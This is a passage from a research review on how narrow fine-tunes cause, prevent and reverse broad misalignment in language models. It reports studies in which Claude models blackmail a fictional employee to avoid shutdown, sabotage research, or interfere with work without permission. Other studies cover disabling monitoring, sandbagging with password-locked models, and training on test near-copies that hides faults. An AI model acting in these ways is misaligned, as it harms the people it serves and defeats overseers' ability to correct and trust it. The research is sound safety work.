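Penalising the 20 features from the financial model also worked for other training data. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, one penalty strength reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow task, giving the intended bad answers about 4% less often in relative terms. This makes the result easier to interpret than Nadaf's, whose projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Penalising random features did not have the same effect, and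 choosing features only by how much they had changed worked less well than the full procedure.

These results are good evidence that one epoch of training (a single pass through the data) produces broad misalignment largely through the selected features. But misalignment may also arise in other ways, since it gradually returned, even under strong penalties, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs.

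They considered whether later layers had learned to work around the penalty, but misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen. It disappeared when they copied the original model's layer-20 activations into the relapsed model as it generated each token, so the cause had to be at layer 20 or earlier. They searched that layer again and found other features that could steer the model. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower when they repeated the long fine-tune, though further routes could still exist. Nadaf reports that Runjin Chen and colleagues had similar trouble when they penalised a trait direction, because training represented the trait along other directions. He reports that his own hard projection, by contrast, still prevented misalignment after a second epoch.

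Drake and Eberstadt describe the misalignment persona as a shortcut that reduces the training loss. On this account, blocking the persona works when the model has an easier narrow solution, and the fault can return when further training makes another broad solution worthwhile. The relapse in BLOCK-EM fits this account but does not test it directly.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes only the training text, so it doesn't require the access to the model's activations that blocking a feature does. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave every training example a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that prompt. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still answered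 new questions in English.

For emergent misalignment, the prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or harmless but odd aesthetic preferences. The models still learned each narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt describing the subtle errors also worked. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors failed, and so did a meaningless string.

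This suggests that the content of the prompt matters. Tan and colleagues propose that it makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. They tested this by first teaching a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although a matching test with a character who used capitals was less successful. The same account would explain why insecure code caused so little misalignment when users asked for it for a class. However, part of the effect may simply come from training with any fixed prompt, according to work by Riché and Warncke cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

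Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat inoculation and preventative steering as two ways of "explaining away" a concept. Both temporarily make the unwanted trait more probable during training, so the weights have less to learn. The researchers planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B's training data, including a habit of mentioning goblins. Both methods substantially reduced these traits, by amounts that varied by trait.

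If inoculation prevents a fault, the model did not need a general change in character to fit the data. But it may have learned the behaviour for contexts that resemble the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against a fine-tune that made them identify as Hitler, using a prompt that asked for answers a famous twentieth-century person might give. No model identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but when the inoculation prompt was used again, 90% of answers did. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived inoculated behaviour more strongly when they produced activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted the strength of this effect better than similarity between the texts alone.

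## How do small fine-tunes on chosen data separate rival explanations?

Investigators block a feature during training to learn how a model picks up a fault from data they already suspect. When a released model has a fault, developers often suspect several parts of its training rather than a single dataset. They can narrow down the cause by fine-tuning copies of the model on small datasets, chosen so that the rival explanations predict different results.

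### Designing the comparison

The investigator lists the possible training causes, works out what each one predicts for a particular fine-tune, and only then trains. A result $r$ helps to choose between explanations $A$ and $B$ only if it is more probable under one of them. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(A\mid r)}{P(B\mid r)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(r\mid A)}{P(r\mid B)}$$

If misbehaviour has a 90% chance of falling under explanation $A$ and an 80% chance under explanation $B$, observing a fall multiplies the odds of $A$ over $B$ by only 1.125. If the chance under $B$ were 10%, the same observation would multiply the odds by 9.

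The comparison also needs a matched baseline, a copy trained from the same starting point on the same amount of similar data but without the feature being tested. Betley and colleagues used their educational-insecure dataset to train such a baseline for their insecure-code experiments.

Fine-tuning can add to the data a model has been trained on but can't remove any of it. An investigator who suspects that harmful data caused a fault can fine-tune an unaffected model on that data and see whether the fault appears. If the suspected cause is missing data, the investigator can only train the faulty model on that data and see whether the fault disappears. Its disappearance wouldn't establish the cause, because added data can fix a fault for reasons unrelated to what caused it.

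### Three explanations for blackmail by Claude 4

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed investigation of this kind. In its best-known test, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that a fictional employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public summary of the work, its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Researchers call such behaviour agentic misalignment, and they call the scenarios honeypots because each contains a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

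In the full technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- **Reward:** the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- **Spillover:** training for other purposes, such as improving capabilities, had generalised badly.
- **Gap:** safety training had not taught Claude how to act in such situations, so it fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI.

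The team now believes that the gap between Claude 4's alignment training and the honeypots is largely responsible. The vast majority of that training consisted of chats without tools, while in the honeypots the model acts on its own and can send emails. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five experiments.

| Experiment | Reward | Spillover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before reinforcement learning | Little misbehaviour | Little misbehaviour | Much misbehaviour |
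| Continue the alignment training | Misbehaviour rises | No clear prediction | Misbehaviour falls a little or stays level |
| Leave out the capability training | No change | Misbehaviour falls | No change |
| Give the AI a name other than Claude | Misbehaviour falls or stays level | No clear prediction | Misbehaviour rises |
| Add examples or stories of good conduct | Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour falls |

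Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic finished pretraining both models before it published the honeypots, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

### Changing what the model expects of an AI

One experiment, which needed no training, put Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it used other, randomly chosen names, though the rate was still high for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. This result counts against the reward explanation, because a habit rewarded in alignment training should be at least as strong under the name Claude as under any other.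 It is weaker evidence about spillover, because safety training could have restrained the Claude character whatever the source of the misbehaviour.

The team then tried to change the model's general expectations about AIs with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains it on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. These texts don't demonstrate how an assistant should reply to a user, so if the model's behaviour still changes, those expectations probably affect how it acts.

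The first documents were 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. A base model generated the stories, which were not specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots. The team trained a base model on the stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and trained a comparison model on only the transcripts. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

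Larger collections had larger effects. A mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, lowered it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so size was not the only difference. In some of these experiments, adding about 12,000 stories in which characters showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in hard conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team does not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

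A probe of this kind needs a check that the documents changed what the model believes, because unchanged behaviour may only mean that the model failed to absorb them. Kutasov and colleagues quizzed their models about the constitution and found that those with better recall also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. Training on documents taught the facts better than training on the same content rewritten as chats. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the new expectations did not fully carry over to the assistant.

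The comparison model in the story experiment was trained on no extra documents, so the improvement could have come from the good conduct in the stories, from reading about AI and ethics in any form, or from the additional training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes the control needed to separate these explanations. OpenAI took a model the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on 230,000 about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

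On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests, both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy that was not, and they usually scored about the same as each other. The three models' average scores on the tests of autonomous action did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may help by making the subject more salient, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behave.

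The blackmail test was a partial exception. The copy trained on good conduct did better than the copy trained on misconduct, so the content had some effect. But training on documents about misbehaving AIs did not make blackmail more common than training on no documents, which counts against the view that such text causes blackmail. Pretraining may already have included so much of this text that adding more made no difference. The documents also differed from Anthropic's, so the result does not show that Anthropic's stories worked only by making alignment salient.

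A simpler experiment used documents as a probe and kept everything else the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote two sets of documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set explained it by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They trained a copy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

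The chats were identical, so the documents must account for the difference. This makes it more plausible that expectations from pretraining influence what a model learns later. It also makes fine-tuning harder to use for diagnosis, because the same dataset can have different effects on models previously trained on different text. A result from a Haiku base model may not hold for Claude Opus 4.

### Training on refusals, reasons and advice

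In its other experiments, Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct. The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts from scenarios very similar to the honeypots, and a judge model had filtered out any in which the assistant took the bait. For the next set, the team generated responses with an extra system prompt that encouraged openness, honesty and respect for rules, then deleted that prompt before training. In these responses, the assistant also avoided the bait but was more likely to discuss its values.

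In the third kind of data, which the team calls difficult advice, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, an engineer at a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains what the decision depends on and suggests who should help make it. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three honeypots.

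| Data added to Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasoning about values, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The comparison between 15% and 3% is fairly well controlled. The scenarios were of the same kind and the assistant always acted properly, so most of the difference has to come from the content of the responses. The results were similar when the team repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. The added system prompt may also have changed other things, such as tone or amount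 of detail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues controlled for the amount of detail by expanding a list of five rules into two versions of the same length. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other added more specific rules. Training on either version reduced agentic misalignment compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better at stopping the model from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one Qwen model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. Reasons therefore seem to help beyond the detail they add, although detail helps as well.

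The last row of the table shows that the subject of the advice data had little effect by itself. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the untreated model's 22%. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error.

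The success of the advice data fits poorly with one version of the gap explanation. If Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted of chats without tools, we would not expect training on 3 million tokens of chat to fix the misbehavior. Perhaps the missing tools mattered less than the older chats' lack of careful reasoning about conflicts of this kind.

The team tested the role of tools more directly with reinforcement learning. It took simple chats in which users made harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful. Mixing in these altered chats made honeypot scores improve somewhat faster, by a statistically significant margin. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

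In a further variation, described in an appendix, the team trained on well-behaved responses preceded by a prompt encouraging ruthlessness. This reduced misbehaviour more than training without the prompt, presumably because training had to compensate for the prompt, as it does for steering that works against the data.

### How training on the test can hide a fault

A model trained on scenarios like those in a test can learn a narrow rule, such as never to blackmail someone over an affair to avoid being shut down. It will then pass the test whether or not it has learned anything more general. The developer can no longer use the test to detect the fault, which may be just as common in other situations as before.

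Anthropic found that training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment that the training had not targeted. The model trained on the advice data, which are much less like the honeypots, had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. This makes it more likely that training on the advice changed the model's conduct in general.

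Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general fix because the model was trained on near-copies of the test. Anthropic's footnotes add that the pretraining data for later models may have included descriptions of the test.

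New scenarios still expose related faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI research project designed to elicit them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time.

### Which results separate the explanations?

Kutasov and colleagues offer three main pieces of evidence for the gap. Better alignment data reduced the fault, as did using documents to change the model's expectations, and the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The first two fixes would probably have worked whatever the cause, so their success doesn't show that the gap caused the fault. Enough examples of good conduct can outweigh a bad habit that came from a faulty reward, from capability training or from fiction. Even unrelated harmless data can remove emergent misalignment.

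The evidence from reinforcement learning separates the explanations better. The team took four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of them already trained on constitutional documents, and trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started with better behaviour stayed ahead, and the baseline improved too. In a separate run described by Anthropic, a scaled-down version of the alignment training lowered the misbehaviour rate only slightly before it stopped improving. If alignment training had been rewarding blackmail, blackmail should have increased in both experiments. The results are therefore good evidence against the reward explanation, provided that the training resembled Claude 4's.

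Kutasov and colleagues go too far when they take the same evidence to rule out spillover. Both runs concentrated on alignment data, so they could not show whether large amounts of reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks had made Claude 4 more willing to pursue a goal by any means.

The baselines provide better evidence on this point, although the team doesn't emphasise it. Models given only pretraining and a small fine-tune on generic chats blackmailed in more than 60% of trials, so reinforcement learning on capabilities was not needed to produce the behaviour in those models. However, the generic chats came from a production run of reinforcement learning, so they may have carried over habits from the model that wrote them. Fine-tuning the base model on conversations written by people would remove this doubt. Capability training could also have added to the fault in Claude Opus 4,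 even if it was not the original source.

If pretraining is the source, it is still unclear which part of it matters. Anthropic publicly attributed the behaviour primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and concerned with its own survival, as Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). In the more tentative technical account, the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

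*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, disputes the public claim. Hyperstition here means that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The comments include two other theories that fit the same data. The model may have drawn on the many stories in which people blackmail each other, treated the affair as an obvious plot device, and played the part of a disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

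A reply in the same discussion separates why Claude blackmails from how to stop it. On this view, the story experiment does bear on the cause, because it shows that expectations from pretraining can still affect behaviour after later training. This reasonably supports the mechanism's plausibility, but it doesn't establish how much of the blackmail came from stories about AI, or rule out stories about people as a source. In October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an earlier article that had presented internet science fiction as the proven cause.

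### Removing the suspected text

The direct test is to remove the suspected text and train again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used keyword lists to filter out text about AI and menacing non-human intelligences, and replaced it with other text from the same collection. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved well for one model and misbehaved for the other.

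Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The team had based its synthetic documents on some of the questions and held out the rest.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
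| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions, so that text seems to contribute to the fault. Adding good examples without removing anything reduced them by 36 points, more than twice as much. The size of an improvement therefore can't be used to estimate how much a cause contributed. For the same reason, the fall in Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% can't be used to estimate how much a suspected cause contributed to the blackmail.

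The experiment is less conclusive about Claude than it appears. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, so it did not isolate the effect of stories about evil machines. The ordinary model scored close to 50%, the rate expected from random choice. It was also the most likely to pick an answer by its position, so some of the difference may reflect confusion rather than bad expectations. Each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, which was too much for the team to repeat the runs and measure chance variation.

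Post-training changed the pattern. After the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time and the filtered model 28%. The rate was only 21% for the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining, but 42 to 43% when such documents appeared only near the end of pretraining. The effect of this kind of text therefore depended on when it appeared in training, possibly because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

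Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, which were closer to the test questions. Anthropic's stories worked, but with larger models and a different test, so the results don't directly conflict.

For Claude, a decisive experiment would be to pretrain three otherwise identical models: one without stories of misbehaving AIs, one without stories of human blackmail, and one with both. All three would then get the same post-training and honeypots. If the blackmail rate fell only when the AI stories were removed, Anthropic's public claim would have strong support. Testing spillover would take less compute, because only the post-training would have to be repeated, with and without the capability tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they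 routinely compare models trained with and without a suspected environment, but they report no such comparison for this fault.

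## What does it show when a little further training removes the behaviour?

Sometimes training on a few hundred examples removes a fault almost completely. This suggests that the fault was shallow and the good behaviour was still there underneath, but only if we assume that a deep fault would take longer to remove and that the training undid the original change instead of compensating for it. If both assumptions held, a short fine-tune would be a way to tell superficial faults from deep ones with little compute.

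### Re-alignment in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. They called the result emergent re-alignment. After 35 steps of four examples each, the secure code had reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and the health advice had reduced it to 0.5%. (This makes 140 examples, though the team gives the total as 120.)

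Health advice contains no code, so the model apparently didn't have to unlearn insecure coding to stop giving malicious answers elsewhere. After retraining, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original field does more to reverse the first fine-tune, while other data mainly suppresses its spread to new subjects. In a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but after 180 steps some were still more common than in the original GPT-4o. The team cautions that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

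Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment remained after much more retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to answer as a Python string, about ten times as many answers were misaligned (0.41%), mostly on two of the eight questions. That is only about ten answers, from three training runs with 100 answers per question. But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and a developer who used only the standard questions would probably have missed the remaining misalignment.

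Realignment changes models' ratings of their own harmfulness as well as their standard answers. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rate themselves as more harmful when misaligned than before the harmful fine-tune or after realignment. But these ratings are also outputs, so they can't show what remains in the weights.

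### Removing the fault with unrelated data

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences. To compare kinds of retraining data, they then fine-tuned separate copies of the misaligned model, each on 2,000 examples of either correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or self-recognition. In the self-recognition task, the model reads a news article and two summaries and has to pick the summary it wrote.

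The team averaged four measures of misalignment: the misalignment rate on the usual eight questions, the error rate on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and, in fictional scenarios, the model's willingness to disable monitoring and its willingness to frame a colleague. Training on any of the four kinds of data reduced the average from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. None of the data dealt with aesthetic preferences, so we can't tell from their success what the first fine-tune had changed.

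Not every fine-tune works, though. In Qwen2.5-32B, the team also trained misaligned models to count the words in a summary.

| Data that caused the misalignment | Effect on word counting | Effect of word-counting training on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | Much worse | Partly reversed |
| Risky financial advice | Slightly worse | Largely reversed |
| Bad medical advice | Better | Not reversed |

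Tagade and colleagues explain this by proposing that a harmful fine-tune damages various abilities along with the model's conduct, and that a narrow fine-tune reverses the misalignment if it restores a damaged ability. Word counting had improved in the medical model, so there was nothing to restore. Self-recognition had fallen to about chance after all three harmful fine-tunes, and training on it reduced misalignment in all three.

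The evidence for this account is thin. It comes from three datasets in one model, and the financial result fits poorly, because word counting had declined only slightly but the reversal was large. The team suggests that the training may have restored other abilities too, but that could explain almost any successful reversal. Abilities and behaviour could also recover together because the weights move back toward their earlier state. A stronger test would measure many abilities in many misaligned models and check whether the damage to each ability predicts how well training on it reverses the misalignment.

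The word-counting failure still rules out the simplest version of the shallow-fault idea, that any further training would restore good behaviour. The task's one-number answers can't fully explain the failure, since the self-recognition answers were also single numbers.

Tagade and colleagues then reversed the order, giving the harmless training before the harmful training. In GPT-4.1, all four kinds of harmless data lowered average misalignment, but only self-recognition data lowered every individual measure. In Qwen, correct financial and medical advice had been best at reversing misalignment, but when given first, both made the misalignment from risky financial advice worse than it was without any harmless training.

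This matters for any explanation that attributes the failure to a gap in training. If the Qwen model had become misaligned because it lacked training on good financial advice, giving it that training first should have protected it. The test isn't decisive, because the harmful fine-tuning may have overwritten what the model learned earlier.

Self-recognition was the most consistent form of prevention, and the team concludes that emergent misalignment destabilises the model's ordinary character instead of giving it a coherent evil one. As further evidence, they found that training on the same summaries with randomly chosen answers increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed-OSS-36B. However, about half of those answers were wrong, and training on wrong answers can cause misalignment in other fields, so the increase may not come from confusion about identity.

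### Answer length as a hidden difference

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. In the second, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment. In the third, the model stayed aligned even though it was trained on the same data that had first misaligned it.

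The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to similar lengths and repeated the experiment, the third stage made the model misaligned again. Results with medical advice were similar. In their abstract, Rao and colleagues state that the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared. But the results they describe concern the resistance to renewed misalignment, and they still report that the model realigned quickly when trained on the length-matched answers. They give no misalignment rates in the text for that run, so it is hard to judge how much the speed of realignment changed.

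They don't explain why length had this effect. The model may have learned to associate short answers with risky advice and long answers with safe advice, and then given long answers to the test questions. Asking the apparently immune model for short answers would test this. Another possibility is that 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones because they contain more tokens. In either case, comparing how quickly two datasets change a model requires matching the length of the answers as well as the number of examples.

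The researchers also looked for an internal sign of the change. An earlier study by Edward Turner and colleagues had found that the direction of a rank-1 adapter's weights turned sharply as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn around step 200 of the first stage, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in the later stages, so they could not have used this measure to tell whether the model had really recovered.

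### Why a recent fine-tune may be easy to undo

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why fine-tuned behaviour reverses so easily. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. The theory covers answers of any length, but its main idea is easiest to follow with one-word answers.

Let $q^+$ be the model's probabilities for each word when its answer is aligned, and $q^-$ the probabilities when its answer is misaligned. Let $p$ be the share of each word in the new training data. If training on one prompt doesn't affect others and adjusts each word's score separately, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes $S$ by approximately

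$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(q^+-q^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\,|q^+|^2 + (1-S)\,|q^-|^2\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the new data, which Huang and colleagues call the driving force. The other two terms depend only on the model's current state and together form the rebound force. This force arises because training compares the model's current probabilities with the data and lowers the probabilities of words the model uses too often. The quantity $|q|^2$, the sum of the squared probabilities, measures how narrow the answers are. It equals 1 if the model always uses the same word and 1/10 if it uses ten words equally often.

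Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are misaligned, so the score $S$ is 0.2, and that its aligned answers are spread evenly over ten words. If the misaligned answers are split evenly between two words, the rebound force is −0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38. If they are spread evenly over ten words, it is −0.02 + 0.08 = 0.06. Training on new data that favour neither kind of answer raises the score in both cases, but about six times faster when the misaligned answers are narrow. By the same argument, if a model has learned to be safe only narrowly, such training lowers its score faster.

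Huang and colleagues tested the theory on three base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models toward safe or misaligned behaviour, then retrained them in the opposite direction. The models quickly returned to about their starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. In another experiment, they taught two of the models to refuse harmful requests, using replies that ranged from one fixed template to many different styles. Compared at the same level of safety, models trained on less varied replies lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety.

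The researchers describe these results only as consistent with the theory, because they could not measure the two forces in models of this size. The theory also assumes that the influence of one example on another keeps roughly the same pattern throughout training, which is more plausible for a short fine-tune than for the long training of a released model.

If the theory is right, the effects of any recent, narrow fine-tune should be quick to remove, and most studies of emergent misalignment use such fine-tunes. Rapid re-alignment would then be about equally likely whether the fine-tune had changed the model superficially or deeply, so observing it would barely change the odds between the two. Quick removal is at most weak evidence that a fault of unknown origin is recent, and relying on it is risky, because about 3 million tokens of advice nearly removed agentic misalignment from Claude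 Sonnet 4, a fault that Anthropic attributes largely to expectations from pretraining.

### Recovery with the original edit still in place

In most of these experiments, nobody knows exactly which change in the weights produced the fault, so nobody can check whether retraining undid it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, avoided this problem by making the change themselves. They estimated a direction for refusing harmful requests in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then removed it from the weights. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the full version of the edit is

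$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W$$

where $d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. These matrices can then no longer write anything along $d$. The researchers used this version in the three Llama models and a partial version, with a different strength in each layer, in the other two.

They then fine-tuned all the weights on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimated that about 0.1% of the examples, roughly 260, were refusals. They also fine-tuned unedited models in the same way. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

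| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then fine-tune | Fine-tune without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 |

The fine-tune raised the average refusal rate from 6% to 61%. In SOLAR, the edit still had some effect afterwards. The edited model refused slightly more often than the original, but the same fine-tune raised the unedited model further, to 79%.

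To find out whether fine-tuning had restored the weights, the team measured how strongly the matrices could write along $d$ at each stage:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edit}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{orig}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edit}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means none of the lost strength returned, and 1 means all of it did. Across 20 runs, which included a second type of edit and a second type of training, the mean was 0.004 and no run exceeded 0.02. For the runs in the table, the mean was 0.010. Recovery of the behaviour was not significantly correlated with recovery of the weights.

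A low $\rho$ could mean that fine-tuning had left this direction alone. In fact, it changed the weights along $d$ 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern that did not undo the edit. Glass and colleagues showed this with a second measure, which compares the edit $E$ with the later fine-tuning update $U$:

$$\text{reversal} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an edit changes two weights by (−2, 1). A later update of (2, −1) cancels the edit exactly, so its reversal is 5/5 = 1, or 100%. An update of (1, 2) is just as large but perpendicular to the edit, so its reversal is 0. The largest reversal in the 20 runs was 0.79%.

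This experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a model has been repaired because it has recovered a behaviour. The researchers knew why the models had stopped refusing, because they had caused it themselves. An investigator who saw only the answers might have concluded that training on a few hundred refusals had repaired the damage, but almost all of the damage remained. Fine-tuning must have restored refusal mostly by some other means. In an earlier abstract, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, the team suggests that the model develops alternate pathways.

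The team did not trace those pathways, and did not remove the refusal direction again after fine-tuning to test whether the recovered behaviour still depended on it. They measured only the output matrices of attention and the MLP, so changes elsewhere could have compensated for the edit. The edit also removed a behaviour that the models already had, and removing a fault added by harmful fine-tuning may work differently.

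The reversal measure could help to settle this for emergent misalignment. Here $E$ would be the weight change from the harmful fine-tune and $U$ the change from re-alignment. A reversal near 1 would show that re-alignment had largely undone the harmful fine-tune. If the reversal were near 0, the original change would still be in the weights and something else would be suppressing the behaviour.

### What relearning speed can show

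Researchers also use short fine-tunes to tell whether a model lacks an ability or merely doesn't show it. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models until an ability seemed to disappear, and found that a little further training brought it back. They concluded that fine-tuning had often added only a thin "wrapper" over an ability that was still there. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested the idea on password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought out the full ability without the password. Some tests for sandbagging, where a model scores below its real ability, rely on the same reasoning.

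In these experiments, the researchers knew that the ability had been there. An auditor who doesn't know this needs to compare the model with a second one that never had the ability, starts from the same score and receives the same training. Fast learning is evidence of a hidden ability only if the first model learns faster than the second.

Huang and colleagues later trained models on a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the behaviour until the scores were close to their original level, and then taught it again. Models with more of the first training relearned faster, although all of them began the last stage with similar scores. The first training had therefore left an effect that didn't show in the scores. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect, and they found it for safety, emergent misalignment, and positive or negative sentiment in film reviews.

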